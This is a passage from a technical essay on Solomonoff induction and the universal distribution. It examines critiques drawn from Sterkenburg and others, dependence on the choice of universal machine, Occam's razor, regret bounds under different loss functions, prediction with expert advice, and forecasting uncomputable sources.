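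In the 2009 thread, Dai found a more general argument, modelled on Berry's paradox about "the smallest integer not definable in a given number of words". With simpler numbers than his, it goes as follows. Let $P$ be any probability distribution over finite sequences. For each $n$, let $x_n$ be the first sequence, in some fixed order, to which $P$ gives a probability below $4^{-n}$. Now define a second distribution $P'$ that gives $x_n$ probability $2^{-n}$, adding up the shares if the same sequence turns up for several values of $n$. Then

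$$\frac{P'(x_n)}{P(x_n)}\;>\;\frac{2^{-n}}{4^{-n}}\;=\;2^{n}$$

The ratio grows without limit, so $P$ does not dominate $P'$. If $P$ is definable, so is $P'$, and therefore no definable distribution dominates all definable distributions.

A reader of the list objected that the description of $x_n$ does not help compute it, so a universal distribution need not give the sequence any special weight. Dai replied by asking how anyone could rule out uncomputable physics that would let somebody build a device to find and output $x_n$. Another reader proposed broadening "computable" to cover whatever such a device produced, but the same problem arises under the broader definition.

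If every definable prior leaves out something describable, it is unfair to fault the universal distribution for failing to include everything. But the argument also makes computability look like an arbitrary place to stop. Abram Demski, another participant in the 2009 thread, noted that other uncomputable distributions dominate Solomonoff's, so his is not the only one that can match every computable rival.

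### Any prior must favour some hypotheses

Suppose the world is computable. The universal distribution also gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and any prior over infinitely many programs must in the long run do something similar. Because the weights add up to at most 1, at most 1,000 programs can have a weight of 1/1000 or more. Likewise, only finitely many programs can have a weight above any given positive threshold, so beyond some length every program's weight is below it.

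This is a very weak preference. The weights can rise with length over the first trillion programs, as long as they eventually fall toward zero, and they need not halve with each additional bit. One could list the hypotheses in any order and give the $n$th a weight of $1/(n(n+1))$, since these weights add up to exactly 1. Shuffling the list would give another equally valid prior. The arithmetic alone gives no reason to choose $2^{-K(\nu)}$, though some authors offer other reasons, for instance that coin tosses produce programs with these probabilities.

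The mixture's regret relative to $\nu$ is capped at $-\log_2 w(\nu)$ bits, so the same counting applies to the guarantees. Under any prior, at most $2^{100}$ hypotheses, about $10^{30}$, can have a cap of 100 bits or less, and infinitely many must have a higher one. The prior therefore determines which sources one is guaranteed to learn quickly. Under the universal prior, these are the sources with short programs, but the arithmetic doesn't make the world likely to be one of them.

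### The choice of universal machine

Which programs are short depends on the choice of universal machine. Proponents usually respond with the invariance theorem, which says that a sequence's complexities on two machines differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. The difference per bit therefore approaches zero as the sequence grows. Sterkenburg stresses that this holds only if the two machines are fixed before the data grow. If the machines are chosen after the sequence, the difference can be arbitrarily large.

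Forecasters who use different universal machines can make opposite predictions from the same data. Let $U$ be a universal machine and $x$ a patternless sequence of a million bits. Build a machine $A$ that prints $x$ followed by endless 1s if its first input bit is 0, and runs $U$ on the rest of its input if the first bit is 1. $A$ is universal because it can imitate $U$ with one extra bit, but it also has a one-bit program that prints $x$. Build $B$ the same way, but with endless 0s after $x$. After observing $x$, a forecaster who uses $A$'s universal distribution is practically certain that the next bit is 1, and one who uses $B$'s is practically certain that it is 0.

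The harm this does depends on when the forecaster picks the machine. $A$'s distribution gives every sequence at least half the probability that $U$'s gives it, so someone who adopts $A$ before seeing any data can never fall more than 1 bit behind a user of $U$ in total log loss. If $x$ appears and a 0 follows it, the forecaster loses about a million bits on that 0, but has already lost about a million fewer bits on $x$ than a user of $U$. Someone who adopts $A$ after seeing $x$ takes the loss on the 0 without that earlier advantage. An early choice can also be bad, though less blatantly. A universal machine might imitate $U$ only after reading a million-bit password and use all its other inputs for one favored theory, which could put its user up to a million bits behind a user of $U$.

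Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological and would admit only "natural" ones, which have short translators to and from an agreed reference machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. Commenters on Dai's list had the same difficulty. One noted that infinitely many families of languages have members that translate easily into each other but not into the languages of other families, so choosing a family is as arbitrary as choosing a language. Another suggested averaging over all universal machines, but someone replied that an average over infinitely many machines needs its own choice of weights. A third guessed that any machine that looks simple to people is within a few thousand bits of the "right" one, though it is unclear what "right" means here. If so, the choice would hardly matter in the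 long run. The guess seems reasonable for the machines people use, but it relies on their sense of what looks simple.

According to Sterkenburg, Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a version of the universal distribution that does not depend on the choice of machine, and concluded that the dependence cannot be completely removed. Solomonoff long considered this dependence a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. In his later writings he gave up the search and treated the choice of machine as a way for the forecaster to include prior information. This is sensible, but it makes the universal distribution much more like an ordinary subjective prior.

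### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Writers on the universal distribution often suggest that Solomonoff's theorem justifies its preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument from the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi as follows. Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simple, that is compressible, sequences. The theorem proves that these predictors are reliable "in essentially every case", meaning that their forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Therefore predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable.

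Sterkenburg's objection uses the equivalence that Wood and colleagues proved between random-input distributions and mixtures. Given this equivalence, we can describe the same predictors without mentioning simplicity, as those that give positive weight to every source a program can approximate from below. Sterkenburg calls such sources effective. "In essentially every case" then means "whenever the true source is effective", so the argument shows only that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. Every Bayesian mixture over a countable class is reliable in the same way about the members of its own class. Even a mixture with a perverse prior, which gave weight 1/2 to some million-bit program and one in a million to a 100-bit program, would converge to the truth if either program generated the data.

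Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter puts the point in terms of dominance, which makes the predictors reliable and holds however one describes them. Describing them in terms of program length is optional. One can replace the fair coin that feeds the universal machines with any computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and apart from a technical condition on the machines, the resulting class of distributions is exactly the same. For example, if the source is a coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten, an input of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35, and an input of ten 0s has a probability of one in ten billion, although the two are equally long. Every probability distribution also corresponds to some code in which more probable sequences have shorter descriptions, so any predictor favours data that is compressible by the standards of some compressor.

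A defender's best response is probably to grant all this about convergence and to ask how long it takes, since that depends on the size of the weights. A prior that gave a 100-bit program a weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ would cap the loss on its output at a million bits instead of 100. The universal weights also protect against other orderings. For any weighting $w$ that a program can approximate from below, there is a positive constant $c$ with

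$$2^{-K(\nu)}\;\ge\;c\,w(\nu)\qquad\text{for every hypothesis }\nu$$

and $-\log_2 c$ is roughly the length of the program for $w$. Suppose that the world favours hypotheses in some peculiar order which a 200-bit program can describe. A forecaster with the universal weights then has a guarantee only about 200 bits worse than someone who knew the order in advance. Few other priors offer anything comparable.

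So the weights still matter under Sterkenburg's argument, because they determine which sources, across an unusually broad range, the forecaster learns within a useful time. But the response can't give a reason to expect that the true source, or the ordering of sources that best suits the world, has a short program on the chosen machine. Occam's razor helps if the world is simple in the relevant sense, much as assuming computability helps if the world is computable.

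### Evidence that the world is simple

The known laws of physics fit on a few pages, and simple theories have often outlived complicated ones. For anyone who already reasons inductively, this gives some support to the assumption that the world is simple. It cannot justify induction from scratch, because expecting the pattern to continue is itself an induction. Short laws also don't guarantee a small $K(\mu)$. A program that forecasts one observer's data by simulating the world needs initial conditions as well as laws, and it has to locate that observer's data within the simulation. A program can stay short by treating unknown details as random, but its forecasts may then be less sharp than those of a longer program.

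Machine learning provides a different kind of evidence. Ordinary files of text and images compress well, unlike almost all sequences of fair coin tosses, and neural networks seem to have a bias that suits such data. Sterkenburg discusses experiments by Chris Mingard and colleagues, published in 2025, on networks that learn Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to a single 0 or 1. They set a network's parameters at random and recorded how often each function came up. The probability of a function $f$ roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K(f)}$, where $\tilde K$ is a measure of complexity derived from the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, and the result changed little with how they drew the parameters. They argue that this would help explain why networks generalise so well if structured data are simple in the same sense, and they see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg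 finds the result interesting but doubts that Solomonoff's theory adds anything to it. $\tilde K$ belongs to one particular compressor, and treating it as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity implies a link to optimality that no computable method can have. He would rather ask which kinds of data this bias suits. The experiments suggest that one practical preference for simplicity suits much of the data people care about, but a match with Lempel-Ziv complexity does not establish whether a short program generates those data.

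## A guarantee that needs no true process in the class

Nobody has established that a program, let alone a short one, computes the probabilities by which the world behaves. But the universal distribution has another guarantee, which holds wherever the data come from. Each component of the mixture gives a probability for the next bit after any past, so we can use it as a prediction method without believing that it describes the source. The mixture then combines the predictions of all these methods, and dominance limits how far it can fall behind any of them.

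### The bound on every sequence

On any finite sequence $x$ to which a component $\nu$ gives positive probability, dominance caps the mixture's regret relative to $\nu$:

$$\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{w(\nu)\,\nu(x)}\;=\;-\log_2 w(\nu)$$

With the universal weights, this cap is $K(\nu)$ bits. The derivation involves no true process and no averaging, so the cap holds even if an adversary who knows the mixture's forecasts picks every bit.

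Gambling gives the same result in terms of money. Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on each bit, and she divides her capital among several managers who never exchange money. On each bit, every manager bets a fraction of his capital on 1 equal to the probability he assigns to 1, and bets the rest on 0. If one manager started with a thousandth of the capital, the gambler always has at least a thousandth of what he would have had if he had started with all of it. Each halving relative to that amount corresponds to one bit of regret, so her regret to him is at most about ten bits.

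The regret also has an exact value. After $x$, the updated weight of $\nu$ is $w(\nu\mid x)=w(\nu)\,\nu(x)/\xi(x)$, so

$$\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}\;=\;\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid x)}{w(\nu)}$$

The mixture falls behind a method only to the extent that the method's weight rises. If a method starts with weight $2^{-100}$, then by the time the mixture is 99 bits behind, the method has half the total weight, and the mixture can fall only one more bit behind it.

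The cap applies to the running total from the first bit. Suppose the same method forecasts badly at first and its weight drops to $2^{-600}$. The mixture is then 500 bits ahead, and it could later lose 600 bits to the method without exceeding the cap. The universal mixture has some protection against this because it also contains methods that start late. One of them gives every bit a probability of 1/2 for the first thousand steps and then follows the method that began badly. Its program is longer than that method's only by the code needed to specify the switch and the number 1,000.

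### What the bound gives up

Solomonoff's convergence theorem starts from the same inequality. It then assumes that one of the components generates the data and averages over the sequences this component would produce.

| | Convergence theorem | Bound on every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the data | A component $\mu$ generates them | None |
| Role of a component | Hypothesis about the source | Rival prediction method |
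| Standard of comparison | The true probabilities | The rival's total log loss |
| Where it holds | On average under $\mu$, and with $\mu$-probability 1 for convergence | On every sequence, at every length |
| Size of the limit | Expected total squared error of about $0.35\,K(\mu)$ | Extra log loss of $K(\nu)$ bits |
| If no component forecasts well | The source itself must be noisy | The source may be regular in a way that the components miss |

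A mixture can be useful even when all its hypotheses are false. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, gives the example of forecasters who treat a sequence as coin tosses when each bit depends on the one before. Suppose it rains on 8 per cent of days that follow a dry day and on 28 per cent of days that follow a wet one, so that one day in ten is wet in the long run. A forecaster who knows these probabilities loses about 0.45 bits a day on average, and one who always gives rain a probability of 0.1 loses about 0.47. A mixture that gives equal weight to 999 coins, with biases 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999, never falls more than 10 bits in total behind the best coin. Over a few years its average loss will therefore be close to 0.47 bits a day, nearly as low as that of the forecaster who knows the true probabilities, even though no coin describes the weather correctly.

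In exchange, we lose any assurance that the forecasts are close to the true probabilities. If a source is deterministic but no program can compress its bits, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, yet the universal distribution loses about a bit per step, as it would by assigning probability 1/2 to every bit. This does not violate the bound, because no computable predictor does appreciably better.

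In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg compares total losses because he considers it too strong to require that the mixture become certain of the right bits whenever some rival does. The mixture's regret can be small even if its forecasts never converge. In Hutter's example of two coins and the sequence 010101..., the forecasts alternate forever, but the mixture's regret relative to the coin that favours 0 only alternates between 0 and 0.58 bits.

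The convergence theorem implies that a rival forecaster who fully believes one of the component measures must be certain that the mixture's forecasts will come to agree with their own. But this only describes what that forecaster should expect, and their beliefs may be wrong.

### An argument from our own limits

The rivals can also be all the computable prediction methods. If every method we could use is computable, the mixture over these rivals does nearly as well as any method we could use, in any world. The mixture is not computable, so it can serve only as a standard of comparison.

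Sterkenburg describes this as a move from *universal reliability* (predicting well whatever the source does) to *universal optimality* (predicting about as well as any other method whatever the source does). Computability then restricts forecasters instead of nature. He quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who wrote in 1985 that it is reasonable to claim any possible statistical analysis must be computable. In 1998, Vladimir Vovk and Chris Watkins similarly proposed limiting the learner rather than the environment, because we know the learner has to compute her strategy. Solomonoff had the idea too, since one of his four 1964 models was a weighted average of "all possible probability evaluation methods".

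Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in reply to the halting-oracle objection. Defenders of the universal distribution also express it by saying that the distribution's components are possible maps, not possible territories. Both versions rely on the original Church-Turing thesis, which is about what people can work out, not on the physical one.

Statisticians routinely derive computable forecasts from uncountable sets of hypotheses, such as all coins with a bias between 0 and 1, even though most of these coins have an uncomputable bias. For example, averaging equally over all the coins gives Laplace's rule, which takes only two additions and one division. But a guarantee that requires each coin to have positive weight cannot cover all of them, because only countably many components can have positive weight.

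### Reichenbach's vindication and Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way in the 1930s. He accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, and tried to show that it succeeds if any method can. He compared the forecaster to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels his way along a path with a stick. The man doesn't know whether the path leads out or over a cliff, but if there is a way out, he will find it by continuing.

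Reichenbach's inductive method was the *straight rule*, which estimates the long-run frequency of 1s by their observed frequency so far. If the frequency of 1s tends to a limit, the rule's estimates converge to it. Reichenbach argued that if there is no limit, no method could find one, so the straight rule succeeds whenever success is possible.

Sterkenburg goes through the standard objections. One is that infinitely many other rules also converge to the limit whenever there is one. Another is that a sequence with no limiting frequency can still be perfectly predictable. An example is the sequence made of one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on. The frequency of 1s swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, but a very short program predicts every bit. Reichenbach replied that a method which predicts such a sequence has a high frequency of success, so applying the straight rule to the method's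 record would lead us to trust it. He never worked out how one rule could deal with both the data and the methods. The mixture makes his reply precise, since it shifts weight towards methods with good records and there is a proven limit on the prediction loss this adds.

The contemporary philosopher Gerhard Schurz bases his defence of induction on similar mathematics. In his *meta-induction*, a forecaster tracks all available prediction methods and gives more weight to those that have predicted better. Regret bounds guarantee, without assuming that the future will resemble the past, that this policy will not do much worse in the long run than any of those methods. Schurz then observes that, so far, methods that extrapolate from experience have predicted better than alternatives such as clairvoyance. Anyone who follows the policy should therefore rely mainly on extrapolation now.

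The objection that other rules share Reichenbach's guarantee still has some force here. Suppose a forecaster has seen a million 1s and copies the mixture at every step except the next, when he gives another 1 a probability of only 1/1000. His total log loss can exceed the mixture's by at most 10 bits, so his guarantee is almost as good. The bound supports a policy over the long run, but it can't show that the next forecast is sensible. Something else, such as the prior weights, has to rule out the 1/1000 forecast.

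### How much a relative guarantee is worth

If all computable methods forecast badly, the mixture may do so too, but a defender can answer that no method avoids this problem. Ryabko (2019) gives a short proof in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*. For any forecaster, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is one that the forecaster gave a probability of 1/2 or less. The forecaster then loses at least 1 bit at every step, no better than tossing a coin. Any useful guarantee must therefore restrict either the sources or the rival forecasters. Sterkenburg adds that a source that defeats every method is not so interesting, because there is nothing we could do about it.

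This seems a good answer for someone choosing between methods, but it gives no reason to expect any method to succeed. Even a method with a perfect record can start to fail tomorrow, and the mixture will fail with it until the weights have shifted to other methods.

The constant is a more practical difficulty. Since some rival has any given finite sequence stored as a table, no single limit on regret can cover all the rivals at once and still tell us anything. The limit has to grow with the rival's complexity. Taking the best of all the individual bounds gives

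$$-\log_2\xi_U(x)\;\le\;\min_\nu\big[-\log_2\nu(x)+K(\nu)\big]$$

The mixture's loss is at most the smallest total obtained by adding a rival's program length to its loss. For example, on 10,000 bits of data, a rival with a 100-bit program and a loss of 6,000 bits gives a limit of 6,100. A rival with a 5,000-bit program and a loss of only 500 gives a better limit, 5,500. A rival with a million-bit program and no loss gives a limit of a million, which is far more than the 10,000 bits lost by coin-tossing.

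A practical forecasting program can fill a megabyte, or eight million bits. The bound relative to such a program is useless for 10,000 yes-or-no forecasts, unless a much shorter program does about as well. Over a billion forecasts, the same constant comes to 0.008 bits per forecast. Choosing a universal machine with the program built in would make the constant small, but this amounts to trusting the program before seeing any data. Even over a billion forecasts, the forecaster may care about only a few, and the bound allows the regret to fall on those.

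To get a useful guarantee from a limited amount of data, we still have to assume a weaker form of simplicity, namely that some short method forecasts those data well. The method need not be true, as the coins in the weather example show, and it only has to work on the data at hand. This is still an assumption about the world, but it is much easier to believe than the assumption that a short program computes the exact probabilities of everything we will ever observe.

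### Rivals that no program can imitate

The argument also assumes that our own methods are computable. If the world contains uncomputable processes, our brains might use one, and we have no separate evidence that minds are computable in a world that isn't. Sterkenburg takes the assumption for granted but admits that the original Church-Turing thesis does not establish it. We must also stipulate that a prediction method is something we can write down as explicit instructions. His example of a doubtful case is Paul, an octopus that picked the winners of matches during the 2010 football World Cup by moving to one of two marked food containers. If a process in nature can count as a method, then the claim that all methods are computable needs some version of the physical thesis after all.

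Part of the answer is that the mixture can use the output of an uncomputable process, such as the aliens' box, once that output appears in the data. Suppose two devices print the same incompressible sequence, with each bit from the first device appearing just before the same bit from the second. No program can predict the first device's bits, but a short program can predict the second device's bits by copying them. After 10,000 bits from each device, the mixture has lost at most 10,000 bits plus the length of the copying program, whereas giving every bit a probability of one half would have lost 20,000.

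The argument fails if a rival has private access to the process. Someone who has the first device and keeps it secret can predict the second device's output without loss. An observer who sees only the second device's output loses about 10,000 bits over the same period, and the regret keeps growing. The argument requires every rival's forecasts to be a computable function of data that the mixture also receives.

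Another way to handle such rivals is to add their forecasts directly to the pool. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, describe *prediction with expert advice*, a field in which a forecaster sees the forecasts of a set of "experts" before each outcome. An expert may be a black box with unknown computing power and private sources of information. The forecaster needs only the experts' forecasts, so anyone who can see which choice Paul the octopus makes in his tank can include him as an expert and give him some weight.

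### How the guarantee depends on the loss

Research on expert advice also scores forecasts in other ways. Let $p$ be the forecast probability of a 1 and $y$ the bit that occurs. *Squared loss* is $(y-p)^2$. *Absolute loss* is $|y-p|$, which is the chance of a mistake for someone who guesses 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.

Log loss is special because a forecaster's total loss depends only on the probability it gave to the whole sequence. Sterkenburg illustrates this with the sequence 00. One forecaster gives each 0 a probability of 1/2, while another gives the first 0 a probability of 1/4 and the second a probability of 1. Both give the sequence probability 1/4, so both have a log loss of 2 bits, but their absolute losses are 1 and 3/4. The dominance argument compares only the probabilities of whole sequences, so it can't bound regret under absolute loss.

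The ordinary Bayesian mixture can do badly under other losses. Suppose every tenth bit is a 0 and the rest are 1s. Forecaster A always gives a 1 a probability of 0.9999, and forecaster B always gives it 1/2. Over 10,000 bits, A is right nine times out of ten but has a log loss of about 13,300 bits, because each 0 adds more than 13 bits. B has a log loss of 10,000 bits, so a mixture that starts with equal weights on the two soon gives nearly all its weight to B. The mixture's absolute loss is about 5,000, compared with about 1,000 for A, and its squared loss is about 2,500, compared with about 1,000 for A. The universal mixture also contains more cautious versions of A, which would help here, but its log-loss bound alone doesn't guarantee a small regret under another loss. With realizability, by contrast, the same mixture has a guarantee for every bounded loss.

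Vovk's remedy, the *aggregating algorithm*, is to update the weights by the loss that matters. After each bit, the forecaster multiplies the weight of expert $k$ by $e^{-\eta\ell_k}$, where $\ell_k$ is the expert's loss on that bit, and then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. The positive number $\eta$, called the *learning rate*, determines how strongly losses affect the weights. For log loss in natural logarithms, $\eta=1$ gives the Bayesian rule. Now define a target loss for each step:

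$$m=-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\eta\ell_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the expert's current weight and the weights add up to 1. As with log loss, these targets add up neatly. If $L_k$ is an expert's total loss and $w(k)$ its prior weight, the sum of the targets is

$$-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_k w(k)\,e^{-\eta L_k}\;\le\;L_k+\frac1\eta\ln\frac1{w(k)}$$

This would be the desired guarantee, with a constant limit on regret, if the forecaster could always meet the target. To meet it, she needs a forecast whose loss is at most $m$ whichever bit occurs. Vovk calls the prediction game *mixable* when some learning rate makes this possible at every step.

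A case with two experts shows why the choice of loss matters. One expert is certain of 0, the other is certain of 1, and they have equal weight. Under squared loss with $\eta=2$, the target is 0.283. A forecast of 1/2 loses 0.25 whichever bit occurs, so it meets the target. Under absolute loss, every forecast loses at least 1/2 on one of the two bits, but the target is below 1/2 for every positive $\eta$. Under squared loss, a compromise does better than the experts' average loss of 1/2, and this gain makes up for not knowing which expert to follow, but there is no such gain under absolute loss. Sterkenburg reports that log loss is mixable for learning rates up to 1 and squared loss for rates up to 2, while absolute loss is not mixable for any positive rate.

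The forecaster can still come close to the target under absolute loss by learning slowly. In the example, a forecast of 1/2 misses it by about $\eta/8$ when $\eta$ is small. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the shortfall is never more than $\eta/8$ per step if the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is convex, meaning that an averaged forecast never loses more than the average of the separate losses. Over $n$ steps with $N$ equally weighted experts, this gives

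$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{n\eta}{8}$$

Increasing the learning rate $\eta$ shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. Their sum is smallest when $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/n}$, and the regret is then at most $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln N}$. The same proof works for an expert with prior weight $w$ if $\ln(1/w)$ replaces $\ln N$.

For a competitor with a 100-bit program and a weight of $2^{-100}$, $\ln(1/w)$ is 69.3. The guarantees are as follows.

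| Loss | Limit on regret, $n$ = 10,000 | Per step | Limit on regret, $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 100 bits | 0.01 bits | 100 bits |
| Squared loss, $\eta=2$ | 35 | 0.0035 | 35 |
| Absolute loss, $\eta$ chosen for this $n$ and this weight | 589 | 0.059 | 5,887 |

The average regret per step still tends to zero under absolute loss, but far more slowly. No algorithm can prevent its worst-case regret from growing in proportion to $\sqrt n$. Suppose a fair coin produces 10,000 bits, and one expert always predicts 0 while another always predicts 1. Any forecaster has an expected absolute loss of 5,000. The better of the two experts, chosen afterwards, has an expected loss of only about 4,960, because the coin usually lands somewhat more often on one side. So any forecaster must have a regret of at least about 40 on some sequence, and the upper bound for two experts is 59. Cesa-Bianchi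 and Lugosi show that the general bound cannot be improved either.

These figures apply to a forecaster who can state a probability or choose a bit at random. If the forecaster must instead name each bit by a fixed rule, an adversary can make all 10,000 guesses wrong. Either the expert who always predicts 0 or the one who always predicts 1 is right at least half the time, so the regret is at least 5,000. Randomising removes this problem as long as the adversary can't foresee the random choices. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) therefore compares the forecaster's expected number of mistakes with that of the best expert, and makes no assumption about how the bits arise.

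The guarantee for absolute loss is better when some expert predicts well. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if the forecaster knows the best expert's loss $L^*$ in advance, she can keep her regret below $\sqrt{2L^*\ln N}+\ln N$. With $2^{100}$ equally weighted experts, the best of whom loses 100 over the 10,000 steps, this limit is 187, compared with the general limit of 589. A forecaster who does not know how long the sequence will be can lower the learning rate as she goes, but this roughly doubles the general limit, to 1,180.

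Unequal weights create a further problem because the best learning rate depends on which competitor turns out to do well. Over 10,000 steps, a rate chosen for a 100-bit competitor limits the extra loss relative to a 1,000-bit competitor to 3,238, whereas the right rate would have given a limit of 1,862. In *Prediction with Expert Advice by Following the Perturbed Leader for General Weights*, Hutter and Poland say the natural rate is the square root of the ratio of complexity to current loss. They found that this rate made the usual weighting methods so hard to analyse that nobody had yet proved a bound for arbitrary weights. They turned instead to an algorithm that adds random noise to the experts' records and follows the expert with the best resulting record.

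## Uncomputable sources that programs can approximate

The guarantee relative to rival forecasters requires no assumption about the source, so it cannot bound how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities. The realizability assumption gives such a bound, but it requires a program that computes those probabilities exactly. In a useful middle case, the true process is uncomputable, but some program forecasts it nearly as well as the true probabilities would.

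### Approximation error plus program length

Let $\mu$ be any measure, computable or not, and $\nu$ any component of the mixture. On every sequence, the mixture's log loss is at most $K(\nu)$ bits above that of $\nu$. Subtracting the log loss of $\mu$ from both, averaging over the sequences that $\mu$ generates, and choosing the best component gives

$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi_U)\;\le\;\min_\nu\big[D_n(\mu\,\|\,\nu)+K(\nu)\big]$$

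The first term is the error of approximating $\mu$ by $\nu$, and the second is the length of the program for $\nu$. If $\mu$ is a component, setting $\nu=\mu$ makes the first term zero and recovers the bound behind Solomonoff's theorem. Ryabko, who derives the inequality for mixtures in general, says it may take some time to absorb, because the second term does not depend on what generates the data. In 1991, the statisticians Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover studied the same kind of sum, divided by $n$, and called its minimum the index of resolvability.

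The best component can change as the data grow. When a longer program approximates the source more closely, its extra length outweighs the gain in accuracy over a hundred bits of data but may not over a billion. The forecaster doesn't have to decide when to switch, because the inequality holds for every component at once.

### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability $\theta$, where $\theta$ is an uncomputable number close to 1/3. Realizability fails, since no program computes the coin's probabilities. But a program can contain $\theta$ rounded to $k$ binary places. Forecasting with a nearby number $q$ instead of $\theta$ costs about

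$$\frac{(\theta-q)^2}{2\ln 2\;\theta(1-\theta)}$$

bits per toss, and rounding puts $q$ within $2^{-(k+1)}$ of $\theta$. Each further place adds one bit to the program and cuts the largest possible rounding loss to a quarter. Over a million tosses, the two costs compare as follows.

| Binary places | Bits to write them | Rounding loss, at most about | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 790 | 795 |
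| 8 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.05 | 12 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.000001 | 20 |

The best choice is about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ places, which is 10 for a million tosses. The squared rounding error is then at most about $1/(4n)$, so the loss over $n$ tosses stays below a constant. The program also needs some fixed code to turn the number into forecasts, and it must mark where the digits end. By a formula Hutter gives for the complexity of whole numbers, specifying that there are 10 digits takes about 7 bits, up to a constant. So the mixture's total expected excess is about 10 bits plus these small terms, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of a bit per toss.

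If the total is 120 bits, the expected number of tosses on which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 4,200 in the first million. Over a billion tosses, the digits take 5 more bits and the limit rises to about 4,300. Unlike the limit for a computable source, this one keeps growing, so the inequality allows large errors to recur forever, though their share of the tosses must shrink toward zero.

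A forecaster who knew that the source was a coin would hardly do better than the universal mixture. In Hutter's formula for averages over continuous parameters, the expected excess grows by about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits per parameter, because $n$ observations typically determine a parameter only to within about $1/\sqrt n$. For Laplace's rule and a bias near 1/3, the formula gives 9.7 bits after a million tosses. Laplace's rule is also computable, so it is a component of the universal mixture, whose excess can be larger than the rule's by at most the length of the rule's program.

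The same reasoning covers more complicated sources. Suppose the probability of a 1 depends on the previous ten bits, through a table of 1,024 uncomputable numbers, none of them close to 0 or 1. If all the rows are used equally often, each is used about a thousand times in a million bits, so five binary places per number are enough. The digits and the rounding then add just under 6,000 bits, or 0.006 bits per step.

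In a *stationary* source, the probability of a pattern does not depend on where in the sequence it appears. The next bit may depend on the whole past, and a finite table may not be enough to describe the source. Ryabko describes a mixture of predictors in which the $k$th predictor learns every stationary source with a memory of $k$ bits, and reports that the mixture's average excess loss tends to zero on *every* stationary source. A program can compute the mixture, so by the approximation inequality the universal distribution has the same property, though the excess may shrink very slowly.

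Some uncomputable sources have no good approximation. One example is a coin whose bias switches between 1/3 and 2/3 from toss to toss, following a patternless sequence. Forecasting 1/2 every time loses about 0.08 bits per toss more than forecasting the true probabilities would, or 82,000 bits over a million tosses. No component does appreciably better, because the past tosses contain no information about the next bias. This source violates realizability, as does the ordinary coin with an uncomputable bias, but here the violation adds to the loss on every toss.

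### Forecasts of the infinite future

Good forecasts of single tosses of the uncomputable coin do not extend to the whole future. Merging, the convergence of forecasts for all events at once, requires the source to give probability 0 to every event to which the forecaster gives probability 0. Leike argues that $M$ fails this requirement for any coin whose bias is an uncomputable number $r$. The coin gives probability 1 to the event that the long-run frequency of 1s equals $r$, while $M$, he says, gives it probability 0. If so, $M$ still gives it probability 0 after any number of tosses.

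This step works for most uncomputable numbers but not all. One exception is the *halting probability*, the probability that a universal machine ever halts when its program is chosen by coin tosses. By running all inputs in parallel, a program can produce a list of fractions that tends to this number, although it can't compute how close each fraction is. It can also print a sequence whose frequency of 1s follows these fractions, and $M$ gives that sequence a positive probability.

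Leike's conclusion still holds for such biases, but it needs another argument. If $M$ merged with the coin, some component would give most long runs of tosses at least a fixed fraction of their true probability. A program could use this component to narrow the bias to a fixed number of candidates at every level of precision, which is possible only if the bias is computable.

Ryabko shows that the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities tends either to 0, in which case they merge, or to 1. For the uncomputable coin it tends to 1, but the events responsible lie infinitely far ahead. The forecasts are still good over any horizon that is short compared with the data. Under Laplace's rule, the expected extra log loss over the next $m$ tosses, after $n$ have been seen, is about $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n+m}{n}$ bits. After a million tosses this is 0.0007 bits for the next thousand,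 half a bit for the next million and 5 bits for the next billion. Leike reaches a similar conclusion for $M$, whose errors over any fixed number of future tosses tend to zero when averaged over time.

A different prior would not remove the problem, because every forecaster merges with at most countably many coins. $M$ merges with the coins whose biases are computable.

### Predictable bits among unpredictable ones

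In the next case, the odd-numbered bits follow no program and no computable probabilities, so they may be impossible to predict, but each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and is perfectly predictable. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that a child would soon see this pattern. Similarly, in a sequence of pictures and labels, a short program may well produce the right label for each picture, even if no program describes how the pictures arise.

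If a fair coin produces the odd bits, the whole source is computable and Solomonoff's theorem applies. For arbitrary odd bits, comparing the mixture with a component $\nu$ that gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and copies it to the next place limits only the mixture's total loss. Over 10,000 bits, $\nu$ loses 5,000 bits, all on the odd places, and the mixture loses at most $K(\nu)$ more. If some partial regularity in the odd bits lets the mixture lose 300 fewer bits on them, it could lose an extra 300 bits on the even places without exceeding the limit.

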